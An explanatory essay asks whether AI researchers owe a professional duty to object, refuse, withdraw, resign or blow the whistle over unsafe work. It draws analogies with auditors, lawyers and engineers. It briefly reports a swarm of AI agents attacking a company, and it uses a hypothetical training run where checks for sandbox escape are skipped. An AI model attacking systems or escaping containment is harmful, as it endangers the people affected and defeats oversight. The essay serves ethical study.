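# Whether AI researchers owe a professional duty to refuse or leave unsafe work

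## What would such a duty require of a researcher?

Some occupations require their members to turn down certain work. An audit firm or a lawyer may have to drop a client who persists in improper conduct, and as a last resort a person may have to quit a job. These are professional duties, which people have because of their occupation, in addition to the duties everyone has and those in their employment contract. People disagree about whether AI researchers have such a duty. Since 2024, a number of researchers have left frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models), citing the danger of the work. Some colleagues who share their fear have stayed. If researchers have a professional duty to refuse or leave unsafe work, some of those colleagues may be breaching it. Otherwise, the people who left did something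 admirable, or perhaps only permissible.

### Duty, permission and supererogation

Moral philosophers traditionally sorted acts into three classes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) describes these as obligatory acts, which are good to do and bad not to do; prohibited acts, which are bad to do and good not to do; and permitted acts, which are neither good to do nor bad not to do. In 1958 the philosopher J. O. Urmson objected that throwing oneself on a hand grenade to save other people fits none of these classes, because the act is good but a bystander who held back would have done nothing wrong. Philosophers call acts that are good but not required supererogatory.

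When a researcher resigns over doubts about a project, how we should judge a colleague who stays depends on which class resigning falls into. If resigning is merely permitted, nobody has grounds to praise the researcher who leaves or blame the one who stays. If it is supererogatory, the one who leaves deserves credit, but the one who stays is still not to blame. The one who stays has done wrong only if resigning is a duty, and that is a serious accusation to make against most of a company's technical staff.

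Admiration for an act does not show whether it was a duty or supererogatory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people often praise someone for doing a duty, for instance when the person had to overcome fear to do it. A bad outcome does not settle the question either. Leaving a supererogatory act undone can have terrible results, which is why some philosophers prefer the wording "good to do but not wrong not to do". If a researcher stayed and a disaster followed, whether staying was wrong would still be an open question.

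Whether a researcher has a duty to resign may depend on how much they would have to sacrifice. The philosopher Joel Feinberg's well-known definition of supererogatory acts, those that go beyond duty, requires great sacrifice or risk. Others disagree, since small favours also go beyond duty. If resigning isn't a duty because it demands too much sacrifice, acts that demand less may still be duties. Some acts are also expected without being duties. The philosophers Horgan and Timmons observe that people expect thanks for a gift and blame those who don't give it, but don't think anyone has a duty to say thank you. A research team might similarly expect a member who knows of a danger to mention it.

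A professional duty also differs from a contractual one in that the employer cannot waive it. A company can release a researcher from any part of her employment contract because she owes those obligations to the company, but a professional duty protects people outside the contract, such as patients, investors or the public.

Then there is what everyone owes. Nobody may knowingly help another person do serious harm, and whoever does so is complicit: they share responsibility for a wrong that others carry out. This applies to the cook in the company canteen as much as to the researcher. As a rough test, imagine a cook who has somehow learned everything the researcher knows. Whatever the cook would also have to do comes from ordinary morality, and the occupation can account only for the remainder. (Even some of that remainder may come from the researcher's larger contribution to the harm and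 have nothing to do with her profession.)

A researcher who says "I personally had to leave" has not yet claimed a professional duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that if only some people have a duty, and it does not rest on their private judgement, they must have it because of some characteristic they share. An occupation could be such a characteristic, but the duty would then bind colleagues in the same occupation too. A professional duty need not include every good act. In medicine, according to the encyclopedia article *Obligation and Supererogation*, institutions now enforce physicians' duties effectively, while tradition has treated some volunteering and heroic sacrifice as going beyond duty.

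A duty, unlike an ideal such as "be responsible about AI," has fairly clear criteria for when someone has met or broken it. Anyone who claims researchers have a duty therefore has to say what act would fulfill it, and there are at least six candidates.

### Six acts, in rough order of cost

Suppose Ingrid works at a frontier AI company. On Tuesday her manager tells her to start a training run on Friday. The run will last several weeks, during which a new model will learn from data and then practise tasks inside a sealed computing environment. The company's rules require safety checks before such a run, but two of them will not be ready until the following week. One tests whether the model could get out of the sealed environment, and the other tests the alarm that should halt the run if it does. The manager does not want to wait because a competitor is about to release a model.

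Ingrid's least demanding option is to object. She tells her manager that the checks are unfinished and asks for a week's delay. If he says no, she can escalate, which means taking the concern to successively higher levels inside the organisation before acting outside it. This takes time and loses her some goodwill. Neither step commits her to refusing the work, so if everyone above her says no, she may still start the run on Friday.

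Ingrid goes further if she refuses this task but stays in her job. She risks a reprimand or dismissal, and the manager may ask someone else to do it. Her replaceability, the degree to which another person would do the same work if she did not, is high here because starting a run that a whole team has prepared takes no rare skill. Once the two checks are complete, she no longer has a reason to refuse.

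Ingrid may instead have concluded that the team will always cut safety checks when a competitor is close. Finishing these two would not bring her back then, and it would be fitting for her to withdraw, which means she stops working on the model altogether. An audit firm or a lawyer who withdraws from one client keeps the others. Ingrid has only one employer, so she can withdraw without losing her livelihood only if the company has another project for her.

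Suppose she resigns quietly and tells people that she wants a change, so nobody outside the company learns about the two checks. She gives up her salary and any unvested equity, meaning shares that the company has promised her but that she loses if she leaves before a set date. She also stops contributing to the company's work, including whatever it was doing well.

If Ingrid resigns publicly, she also makes her reasons public. She then risks her standing with other employers and a dispute with her old one over what she may reveal. She will probably talk about the company's general attitude to risk and say little about the sealed environment or the alarm, since those details are likely to be confidential.

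Whistleblowing means disclosing wrongdoing or danger to someone inside or outside the organisation who can act on it. In its most serious form, Ingrid gives a public body the date of the run and the state of both tests, which are the details it would need. She can do this without resigning, so it is uncertain whether whistleblowing belongs at the top of the scale. A confidential report that the law protects might harm her less than a public resignation would, while an unprotected one might end her career and get her sued.

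The acts differ in whether Ingrid keeps contributing to the run and in who learns of the danger. Quiet resignation ends her contribution but informs nobody, while an objection informs her superiors but may leave her contribution unchanged. So the choice among them depends on what the duty is for. Someone who thinks it exists to keep researchers from taking part in wrongdoing will treat refusal and resignation as central, whereas someone who thinks it exists to protect the public will care more about escalation and disclosure and may regard a quiet resignation as close to useless. A duty could also require only the less demanding acts, and treat resignation and anything more demanding as praiseworthy but optional.

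### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the standard terms for this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about how people respond when a firm, organisation or state declines. They can leave (exit) or try to change it from within (voice). According to Tufts University's summary of the argument, *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, exit frees people from continued complicity in what the group does and can also improve the group by signalling dissatisfaction. Ingrid's objection is voice, as is a report to an authority, while her quiet resignation is exit. Refusing a task or withdrawing from a project is a partial exit, and a public resignation combines exit with voice.

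Hirschman's assumptions about the costs of exit and voice do not easily apply to AI researchers. In a later essay on exit, voice and loyalty, he recalled assuming that exit was generally costless, except where loyalty holds people back, and that voice was costly because it takes customers and members time, effort and perhaps money. That fits a shopper who switches brands of coffee, but Ingrid may lose a fortune in shares if she leaves, while speaking to her manager means an awkward meeting. Hirschman also came to think that the cost of voice can turn into a benefit, and there are hints of this at the frontier AI companies. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes largely permissive policies that let researchers give their views of the AI race on X, and reports that some outspoken researchers have become nearly as influential in the debate as their chief executives.

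An employer has more reason to listen to a researcher's objections if the researcher might leave and would be hard to replace. Curi reports that the best AI researchers are in extremely short supply and that competition drove pay for the most elite into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Curi also reports that an anonymous OpenAI investor thinks chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep the best researchers. But only a small group has this leverage, and a manager has less to fear from a junior researcher with the same complaint.

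Exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman later described the relation as hydraulic, because when pressure escapes through exit, less of it remains to drive protest. In his example of public schools, officials may welcome hearing fewer complaints when the parents who complain move their children elsewhere. The equivalent in an AI company would be worried researchers leaving one at a time until nobody in meetings asks for a delay.

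Critics have long complained that Hirschman gave no formal model of how these forces combine, and his theory does not predict which effect will be stronger at a given company. The theory does help distinguish the threat of leaving from leaving itself. The threat gives management a reason to heed a researcher's objections, but a researcher who leaves can no longer object from inside. A duty to leave at the first sign of trouble would use up the threat at once, and a researcher committed to staying whatever happens would have no threat to make. If the duty took effect at a known point, after escalation had failed, management could see the departure coming while there was still time to prevent it.

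### Who the researchers are

An AI researcher need not have a particular degree. In *Good people refuse to do bad things*, the software blogger Antonin (2026) remarks that Jacob Coxon, who resigned publicly from Anthropic in September 2026, has no doctorate and is in effect an engineer. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. That made him a capability researcher, someone whose work makes models more powerful. Ingrid is one too. The case for complicity is simplest for capability researchers, because their work contributes directly to the model that may do harm.

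A safety researcher's work is to find, measure or reduce the dangers of models. According to NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?*, one such researcher, Mrinank Sharma, headed Anthropic's safeguards research team until he resigned in February 2026. In the invented case, the safety researcher is the person still finishing the two tests. If he leaves on Wednesday, the run may start on Friday with the tests further from completion than if he had stayed, so he seems to have a reason to stay. But his work may also help the company release its next model sooner, and his presence may reassure colleagues who ought to be worried. Any simple rule about leaving must account for the other well-known departures from safety posts on NDTV's list, such as those of Jan Leike and William Saunders from OpenAI in 2024.

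Evaluators test what a model can do and report the result, either inside the company or for an outside body. Suppose the manager asks an evaluator to record Ingrid's two checks as passed, based on results from last year's model. The evaluator is in a position like an auditor's, because other people will rely on the finding without repeating the work. A duty may require the evaluator only to refuse to sign, and if she resigns, the company may find someone else who will sign.

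Some staff write the safety reports that accompany a release. David Robinson was responsible for these reports at OpenAI before he resigned, according to the Greek news site Dnews' *Παραιτήθηκε επικεφαλής ασφαλείας της OpenAI*. If a manager wants the report to state falsely that every check was complete before training began, the writer would have to refuse, as would any employee. The job may add a duty to the report's readers, who often have no other way to learn what happened. This duty might require the writer to correct a misleading passage that someone else drafted, whereas an ordinary employee could let it pass.

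### Why the question became pressing in autumn 2026

Researchers had resigned with warnings before, including in February 2026, as Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up*. Outsiders could attribute such departures to disagreement about whether the danger was real. That explanation became harder to sustain in the autumn, because people who stayed began to describe the danger in much the same terms as people who left. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that can act on their own, had attacked the company Hugging Face. On 9 September Coxon resigned, warning of a race towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed his view. One of them, the team lead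 Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, in a post that Antonin quotes. Within a week, heads of frontier AI companies were calling for a slowdown themselves, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*. More than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google backed a petition for "pacing the frontier", Curi reports, and at the start of October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called mishandling sensitive information. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, wrote to researchers in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), asking them to go but granting that they had real reasons to stay.

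## When must an auditor walk away from a client?

A company's managers draw up its accounts, and outsiders such as shareholders, banks and suppliers rely on them but cannot inspect the books. An auditor, an accountant from an independent firm, inspects the books for these outsiders and gives an opinion on whether the accounts contain a material misstatement, meaning an error or falsehood large enough to affect the decisions of people who use them. The company benefits too, because outsiders trust accounts more when an auditor has checked them. So an auditor who stays with a client she knows is breaking the law lends it some of her credibility, even if every figure in the accounts is right.

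Illegal conduct by a client looks like a good reason for an auditor to resign, and some did, but regulators were unhappy with the result. *Post-Implementation Review* (2026), from the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), which writes the profession's international code, reports that after the Enron, WorldCom and Parmalat scandals of the early 2000s, regulators worried about auditors "simply resigning" when they came across illegal conduct. Regulators also complained that the code's duty of confidentiality kept accountants from alerting public authorities in time. An auditor could therefore resign without telling the authorities what she knew. In 2016, after six years of work, IESBA approved new rules on how accountants should respond to non-compliance with laws and regulations (NOCLAR). The rules took effect in 2017.

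### The steps before leaving

National accountancy bodies adopt the code for their members. *The Chartered Certified Accountants' Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2026), from the large international body ACCA, reproduces the edition in force in 2026. Section 360 covers accountants who serve clients, with the strictest requirements for auditors, while Section 260 covers accountants employed by a company. Both apply to fraud, bribery and money laundering, and to breaches of environmental and public health and safety law.

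Suppose Marta leads the audit of a paint manufacturer. A licensed contractor has to take away the factory's waste solvent. Marta notices that payments to the contractor stopped in March, although the factory made more paint than the year before. A foreman tells one of her staff that workers now empty the tanks into a stream at night.

Marta must first understand what happened, or might happen, and in what circumstances. A suspicion is enough to start this. She does not need to know more law than the audit requires, since only a court or similar body can finally decide whether the company broke the law. She may consult lawyers or her professional body in confidence. She could drop the matter if it were clearly inconsequential, like a single spilt drum, but months of dumping are not. She asks for the contract and learns that the plant manager cancelled it.

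Marta must then raise the matter with management, usually at least one level above the people involved, so she goes to the chief executive. She has to advise him to repair the damage, prevent further breaches, and inform the authorities where the law requires it or the public interest makes it necessary. (Some laws, such as those against money laundering, forbid an accountant to alert the client, and she must obey them.) The chief executive promises to look into it. A week later Marta finds an email in which he approved the cancellation to save money.

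Because Marta now believes management is involved, she must take the matter to "those charged with governance", which usually means the board. The board hires a new contractor and the dumping stops, but nobody has tested the wells downstream. The board also keeps the chief executive and decides not to tell the environment agency, although the law in her country requires the company to report such a discharge.

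Marta must judge the board's response. Under the code, she should consider factors including whether the board acted promptly, investigated properly, dealt with the consequences, reduced the risk of a repeat and told the authorities where appropriate. The board has done some of this, but not the part that matters most to people who drink the water.

The auditor must then decide whether the public interest requires further action. This depends on factors such as how urgent the situation is, how widespread the misconduct is within the company, whether it is likely to recur, whether she still trusts the integrity of the people in charge, and whether there is credible evidence of substantial harm. She must also consider whether a reasonable and informed third party would probably think she had acted appropriately. Having this standard as well as her own conscience protects her from later claims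 that she overreacted and makes it harder for her to excuse doing nothing.

The code gives two examples of further action Marta might take, which are telling an authority even if no law obliges her to and withdrawing from the client where the law permits it. Whether to tell an authority depends mainly on how serious the harm is, but also on whether some authority can act on the information, whether the law protects her from liability and retaliation, and whether anyone would be in physical danger. If disclosure is legal and she acts in good faith, the code releases her from confidentiality for this purpose. She must also consider whether to warn the client first. If she had learned in the afternoon that workers were going to empty a tank that night, she could have considered whether to speak to management or the board and then gone straight to the agency.

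The code adds that withdrawing "is not a substitute for taking other actions that might be needed". If Marta had left after the chief executive's vague promise, the board would not have heard from her and the dumping might have continued. In countries where the law limits what else an accountant can do, the code accepts that withdrawal "might be the only available course of action". Marta's country has an environment agency that can act, so she has a strong case for reporting the discharge. If she then withdraws, the agency has the facts and she no longer vouches for the company.

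Whatever she decides, she must record how management and the board responded, which options she considered and why she chose as she did.

### Is leaving ever required?

According to a guide printed with the code, "shall" imposes an obligation, "may" gives permission, and "might" refers to something that could happen. The auditor "shall" understand the matter, discuss it, assess the response and determine whether to do more. Withdrawal appears only in a list of things that she "might" do. The code therefore makes escalation a duty but leaves withdrawal to the auditor's judgement, and no breach by a client, however grave, automatically obliges her to leave.

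Withdrawal can be close to a duty, although one that depends on Marta's own finding. If she determines that the public interest requires further action, and the law rules out every option except withdrawal, she probably could not stay and still comply with the code. She must go through the internal steps before withdrawing, but the code does not require her to try disclosure first, and she can do both.

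The code does not set a number of warnings after which an auditor must leave. Whether a breach persists matters because it shows how management responded and whether the breach is likely to recur. An auditor has little reason to leave a company that breaks the law once and promptly repairs the damage.

The integrity of the people in charge can matter more than the size of the breach. Under the code, an auditor might lose confidence in them if, for example, she suspects that they took part in the breach, or if they know of it and have unlawfully failed to report it within a reasonable time. Marta has met both situations. An auditor cannot check every transaction herself, so she relies partly on what managers tell her. Once she has good reason to think that the chief executive lies, she also has to doubt his answers about stock, debts and lawsuits, so a problem that began with the stream now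 affects the whole audit.

The International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which govern how auditors work, treat withdrawal in much the same way. Under ISA 240, which covers fraud, an auditor must work out her legal and professional responsibilities if fraud creates exceptional circumstances that cast doubt on whether she can continue. She must also consider withdrawing, where the law allows it. An example is a client that fails to take the action she considers necessary, even if the fraud is too small to be material to the accounts. If she withdraws, she must discuss her reasons with management and the board and find out whether she has to report them to a regulator or to whoever appointed her. A revised ISA 240 applies to accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, so audits of calendar-year 2026 accounts still follow the older text.

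ISA 250 (Revised) covers laws and regulations more generally. Under its guidance, an auditor may consider withdrawing when management or the board does not take the remedial action she thinks appropriate, or when the breach casts doubt on their integrity. As under the code, withdrawal does not replace her other responsibilities. National regulators can add to the international standards. In the United Kingdom, the Financial Reporting Council revised two of its own standards to strengthen how auditors assess the risk that law-breaking has distorted the accounts, as Umesh (2026) reported in *FRC revises two audit standards to tighten compliance checks*.

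ISA 705, the standard on audit opinions, comes closest to requiring an auditor to leave. Suppose the paint manufacturer's managers refuse to let Marta see the bank records, and the misstatements this could hide are both material and pervasive. If she cannot get the evidence another way, she must withdraw where that is practicable and lawful. Otherwise, she must state in her report that she gives no opinion. Under a similar rule in the code's general framework, an accountant must decline or end the work if she cannot remove a threat to her objectivity or another basic principle, or reduce it to an acceptable level. Both rules apply when an auditor can no longer do her own job properly, and bad behaviour by the client is not enough on its own to trigger them.

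This difference is reasonable because an auditor who stays can warn outsiders by publishing a critical opinion, which most employees cannot do. If the paint manufacturer owes a large sum for cleaning up the stream and leaves it out of the accounts, Marta can state in her report that the accounts are wrong. Shareholders may learn more from that than from her departure. But her opinion covers only the accounts. If the clean-up cost is small, the accounts may be acceptable while the wells are still unsafe, and then only disclosure to the agency does much for the people who use them.

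### Accountants inside the company

Section 260 applies a similar procedure to accountants on the company's own staff, but requires much less of junior ones. The paint manufacturer's finance director counts as a senior accountant because she has significant influence over the company's money and staff. She must discuss the matter with her superior and take appropriate steps to bring it to the board and have the damage put right. She must also decide whether the external auditor needs to know. If the response is poor, she might inform a parent company, tell an authority or resign. As with auditors, the code does not treat resigning as a substitute for the other steps.

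A junior accountant who processes the contractor's invoices has fewer duties. He must try to understand the matter and tell his immediate superior, or the next level up if his superior appears to be involved. In exceptional circumstances he may go to an authority. The code does not mention resignation for him, though he is free to resign. *Post-Implementation Review* attributes the different treatment to accountants' different capacities and spheres of influence, and to what the public expects of them.

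Both sections apply only to breaches of law, which matters for any comparison with AI research. If the paint manufacturer could lawfully empty its solvent into the stream, Marta would have no NOCLAR procedure to follow, however many people became ill. Ingrid's AI company is breaking its own safety rules, but that alone would not bring her case within these sections.

### Making a departure informative

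Outsiders can learn little from an auditor's unexplained departure, since companies also change auditors to save money or because a contract has run out. Several laws therefore require a disclosure when an auditor leaves.

Section 10A of the US Securities Exchange Act, added by Congress in 1995, applies to companies that file accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). An auditor who becomes aware of a possible illegal act must inform management and make sure that the board's audit committee knows, unless the act is clearly inconsequential. She must also report her conclusions directly to the board if the act materially affects the accounts, management and the board have not put it right in good time, and she reasonably expects this failure to justify a non-standard audit report or her resignation. The company then has one business day to notify the SEC and give her a copy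 of the notice. If she does not receive the copy, she must either resign or send her report to the SEC within the next business day.

An auditor may keep the client or resign under Section 10A, but once the company has failed to notify the SEC, she must give the SEC her report by the same deadline either way. People often summarise this as "resign or report", which makes resignation sound like a way to avoid reporting. Congress also protected auditors from private lawsuits over what they state in these reports.

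Most departures never reach that point, and a more routine rule covers them. When an auditor resigns or is dismissed, the company must report it to the SEC on Form 8-K within four business days. The company must state whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed, describe certain disagreements with her over the previous two years, and disclose any warning from her that she could no longer rely on what management told her. It must then ask her for a letter stating whether she agrees with this account, and file the letter publicly. The company need not give a reason for every change, so the filing may reveal little about why an auditor left if she had only a vague unease. But if the company falsely describes the parting as friendly after a serious dispute, she can contradict it in her letter.

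Under section 519 of the UK Companies Act 2006, an auditor who leaves a public interest company (broadly, a listed company, a bank or an insurer) must always send it a statement of her reasons. Her resignation has no effect without one. The Act makes exceptions for other companies, for instance where the reasons are routine and shareholders and creditors have nothing to learn from them. If the statement contains anything they ought to know, the company must send it to shareholders within 14 days or ask a court to find that the auditor is using it to give needless publicity to defamatory claims. Unless the company goes to court, the auditor also sends a copy to the public register of companies.

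The international code also gives an auditor who withdraws over suspected illegality a duty to the next firm. If that firm asks what it should know before accepting the audit, she must provide all the relevant facts she thinks it needs to decide, even if the client refuses permission, unless the law forbids it. If the new firm cannot reach her, it must take reasonable steps to find out another way, such as asking third parties or looking into the background of management. This rule cannot stop another firm from accepting the paint manufacturer, but it makes it difficult for that firm to claim later that it did not know. Researchers have studied who takes on clients that auditors drop.

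Together, these rules make exit a form of voice, in Hirschman's terms. The auditor's departure informs a regulator, the shareholders or a successor, and in some cases she cannot leave without explaining why. The rules also make her threat to leave more serious, since management knows that others may learn her reasons.

### What accountants report about the rules

Nearly ten years after the NOCLAR rules took effect, IESBA is checking whether they work. On 1 April, IESBA (2026) invited accountants, firms, regulators and others to share their experience with the rules. According to its project page, *Non-Compliance with Laws and Regulations (NOCLAR) Post-Implementation Reviews (PIRs)*, the board planned to consider an analysis of the responses at its December 2026 meeting. At the start of December, the evidence consisted of answers from individual organisations, several of which have a professional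 interest in how the rules are judged.

Adoption seems broad, at least in Europe. Of the 23 European jurisdictions covered by Accountancy Europe's *IESBA's NOCLAR Post‑Implementation Review* (2026), fourteen had adopted the rules in full and two in part, and most of the others had equivalent requirements in national law or professional regulation. The review found no gaps large enough to call for fundamental changes. But adoption doesn't show whether auditors follow the rules, and an auditor in any of those countries might still keep quiet.

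The audit network RSM International described its experience in more detail in its answer to IESBA's survey. Its member firms had come across cybersecurity and data protection breaches, money laundering and misappropriation of assets, mostly at audit clients. Partners and staff said they felt better equipped to discuss such matters with a client. One of IESBA's aims was to stimulate reporting, but RSM had seen no discernible increase in reported cases since the rules took effect in 2017. The rules may deter some misconduct, or they may have changed little because, as RSM points out, many countries already had similar requirements. RSM didn't say how often its firms voluntarily told an authority or withdrew from a client, so its answer can't show whether auditors ever use these last steps of the procedure.

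RSM says that when an authority such as the US Department of Justice is investigating a client, the client's lawyers may refuse to hand over information, which makes it hard for the auditor to judge how the matter affects the accounts. It also says that confidentiality can still conflict with the public interest, and that accountants in some countries lack effective whistleblower protection and face a personal risk of retaliation, which affects whether they are willing to report. RSM finds the code complex as well, because an auditor has to understand and discuss a suspected breach under both the code and ISA 250, with overlapping paperwork. It asked IESBA to merge these requirements or separate them more clearly, and to state explicitly that an accountant should skip any step that local law forbids.

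Smaller practices seem to encounter the rules in more routine situations. ACCA reported in its *IESBA Post-Implementation Review (PIR) Survey* response (2026) that the vast majority of NOCLAR questions to its advice service for British members concerned money laundering reports and tax errors. Occasionally a member asked about breaches of standards inside an accountancy firm, for example because someone had witnessed one or was under pressure to commit one. An accountant in that position has no client to leave, because the concern is about colleagues or superiors at their own firm.

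## What must lawyers, engineers, doctors and company directors do?

Lawyers have a stricter duty to leave than auditors in one respect, even though their job is to represent the client and keep its secrets. An auditor's job is to vouch for the client to outsiders. A lawyer must withdraw if a client persists in using her work to commit a crime, whereas an auditor whose client keeps breaking the law must judge for herself whether to withdraw.

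### When a lawyer must drop a client

The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct for US lawyers. The rules bind lawyers only in states that adopt them, and states often make changes when they do. A state can discipline a lawyer who breaks its version, with penalties from a reprimand to the loss of her licence.

Under Rule 1.16, a lawyer must withdraw if continuing would break the professional rules or another law, or if the client persists in using her services for a crime or fraud after she has explained why she cannot help. (She must also stop if illness materially impairs her work or the client dismisses her.)

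Suppose the paint manufacturer's chief executive asks Daniel, a lawyer at an outside firm, to tell the environment agency that a licensed contractor still collects the waste solvent. Daniel knows this is false. The request alone does not oblige him to withdraw, since clients sometimes ask for such things hoping no professional rule forbids them. He refuses and explains why. If the chief executive drops the idea, Daniel can go on advising the company, even about the penalties it faces for the dumping. If the chief executive insists, Daniel must withdraw.

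The rules forbid Daniel to assist conduct that he knows is criminal or fraudulent, and "knows" means actual knowledge. If he only reasonably believes that the company is involving him in something criminal, he may withdraw. He may also withdraw because the company misused his work in the past or insists on something he finds repugnant, but the rules do not require a lawyer to leave for reasons of conscience.

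A court can override both the right and the duty to withdraw. If Daniel is defending the company at trial, he may need the judge's permission to withdraw, and the judge can order him to stay even if he has good cause to leave. The judge may ask for his reasons, which he may have to keep confidential. Under the ABA's guidance, courts should ordinarily accept a statement that "professional considerations" require him to stop. When he leaves, he must take reasonable steps to protect the company's interests, such as giving notice and handing over its papers.

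A lawyer could try to avoid the duty to withdraw by asking no questions. In 2023 the ABA made this harder by requiring lawyers to inquire into the facts of each representation, at the start and throughout, with more scrutiny where the risk is greater. Federal pressure over money laundering prompted the change, and the ABA's delegates approved it after a contentious debate, according to the ABA Journal's *ABA House amends Model Rule to address anti-money-laundering efforts*. Opponents worried about the cost, the loss of clients' trust and a greater risk of discipline for lawyers. In April 2024 the Colorado Supreme Court's Standing Committee on the Rules of Professional Conduct knew of no state that had adopted the change. North Dakota has since added the duty to inquire to its own rule (North Dakota Courts, *Rule 1.16 Declining or Terminating Representation*, 2025).

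### Taking a matter up the organisation

If Daniel withdraws and the board never learns why, the chief executive can hire another lawyer and carry on. Rule 1.13 guards against this by making the company Daniel's client, rather than the managers who instruct him. The Florida Bar's *Rule 4-1.13* requires a lawyer to act when they know that someone in the organisation is violating a legal obligation to it, or is breaking the law in a way that might reasonably be attributed to it, and substantial injury to the organisation is likely.

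The text published by Washington Courts then requires Daniel to take the matter to a higher authority in the company, and to the board if necessary, unless he reasonably believes that the company's interest does not require this. The board may insist on a clear violation of law or fail to deal with it in time. If so, and if he reasonably believes that substantial injury to the company is reasonably certain, ABA's *Rule 1.13* lets him disclose information outside the company, but only what he reasonably believes necessary to prevent that injury. The ABA (2022) text also requires a lawyer who withdraws in such circumstances, or who believes the company dismissed him for escalating, to try to ensure that the company's highest authority knows he has left.

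Under Rule 1.13, only injury to the company counts. Poisoning the people who drink from the wells is relevant only because it could bring fines and lawsuits against the company. A separate rule, 1.6, permits but does not require a lawyer to reveal confidences to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm.

### The SEC's plan for a "noisy withdrawal"

After Enron collapsed, Congress required the SEC, in Section 307 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, to set minimum standards for lawyers who represent listed companies before the agency. The standards had to include a rule on escalation inside the company. The SEC's *Implementation of Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys* (2002) proposed more than Congress had required.

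The proposal covered a lawyer who had reported a violation up to the board without getting an appropriate response. An outside lawyer would have to withdraw at once if she reasonably believed that a material violation was under way or about to happen, and would probably cause substantial financial injury to the company or its investors. Within one business day, she would have to tell the SEC that she had withdrawn for "professional considerations". She would also have to disown any part of the company's filings that she had helped prepare and believed might be materially false or misleading.

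This became known as a noisy withdrawal, because it would alert the regulator without revealing what the company had done. The SEC thought a silent withdrawal would probably help a company carry out the violation. The company's chief legal officer would also have had to tell the replacement lawyer why the first one had left, much as a departing auditor must inform the next firm.

In-house lawyers would also have had to disown tainted filings, but not to resign. The SEC called compulsory resignation "unreasonably harsh", since it is more severe than withdrawing from one client's work and in-house lawyers have less freedom to act in practice. If the violation was over and had no continuing effect, both in-house and outside lawyers would have been allowed but not required to take these steps. The SEC could have censured a lawyer who broke the rule, or suspended or barred her from practising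 before it.

In January 2003 the SEC adopted the escalation rule, which does not require anyone to inform an outsider, and postponed the rest of its proposal, including the noisy withdrawal. More commenters had opposed the noisy withdrawal than supported it, according to the SEC's *Implementation of Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys* (2003). Some doubted that Congress had given the SEC the power to require it, and others expected conflicts with state ethics rules or foreign confidentiality laws. Several predicted that companies would keep lawyers out of meetings where they might hear something reportable. If so, the requirement would have led to fewer warnings inside the company as well as outside it. Supporters replied that the escalation rule needed a further step when the board refused to act.

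The SEC then proposed a compromise in which an outside lawyer would withdraw and notify only the company, which would have two business days to disclose the withdrawal publicly. An in-house lawyer would stop taking part in anything connected with the violation but keep the job. By March 2022 the SEC had adopted neither version. Lee (2022), in *Remarks by Commissioner Lee at PLI’s Corporate Governance*, added that the SEC had never brought a case finding a breach of the escalation rule. She thought that state bars lacked the resources, and perhaps the expertise, to police legal advice to listed companies. *“Minimum Standards” for Lawyers Practicing Before the SEC* defends the SEC's inaction, citing lawyer-client privilege and the tradition of state regulation. It also questions whether the SEC can still make new rules under section 307, whose deadline passed in 2003.

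### Engineers and unsafe designs

The code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) requires engineers to put public safety, health and welfare first. An engineer whose judgement is overruled in circumstances that endanger life or property must notify her employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate". This duty is wider than that of auditors and lawyers, who can usually choose whether to inform outsiders, and it applies even if no one has broken the law.

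A separate provision bars the engineer from completing, signing or sealing plans that fall short of engineering standards. If her employer or client insists, she must notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project. The code does not tell her to leave the company, but an employer that insisted on the plans may well dismiss her.

The NSPE's Board of Ethical Review, which gives opinions on how the code applies to particular cases, faced that problem in Case 65-12. Company A had designed machinery for Company B to build. Company B's engineers found errors in the plans and thought the machines might endanger the lives of people near them. They told their managers, who passed the concern to Company A. Company A's engineers considered the design safe, and Company B's managers ordered their engineers to go ahead. The Board found Company B's engineers justified in refusing to take part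 in production as long as they believed the product unsafe, and recognised that they would probably lose their jobs.

As in many disputes about technical risk, competent engineers disagreed. The Board did not require Company B's engineers to prove their colleagues wrong before refusing. But its finding that the refusal was "justified" shows only that the engineers were allowed to refuse, not that they had to. A duty to refuse would have to come from the code's provisions on substandard plans and overruled judgements.

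The Board separated rights from duties more explicitly in Case 82-5. An engineer at a defence contractor told his superiors that a subcontractor whose work he had reviewed was causing excessive costs and delays. They rejected his advice. When he persisted, they put a critical memo in his file and then placed him on probation. The Board decided that he had no duty to continue his campaign or to report his concerns to an authority, though he had an ethical right to do so as a matter of personal conscience. He had alleged waste of public money, but no danger to health or safety. The Board warned that an engineer who blows the whistle in such a case may have to accept losing his job.

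Breaking the code has limited consequences for many engineers. The NSPE can discipline only its members, and the Board's opinions are advisory. Many state licensing boards have a similar rule on overruled judgements, and state boards can suspend or revoke an engineer's licence. However, most engineers in US industry have no licence, because many state laws exempt people who work for manufacturers from needing one.

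The best-known case of an overruled engineer is that of Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the space shuttle's booster rockets at Morton Thiokol, which built them for NASA. Boisjoly feared that the rubber rings sealing each booster's joints would fail in the cold. In July 1985 he warned his managers in writing that lives were at risk. On 27 January 1986, the evening before the shuttle *Challenger* was due to launch in freezing weather, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA in a conference call not to launch below 53°F (12°C).

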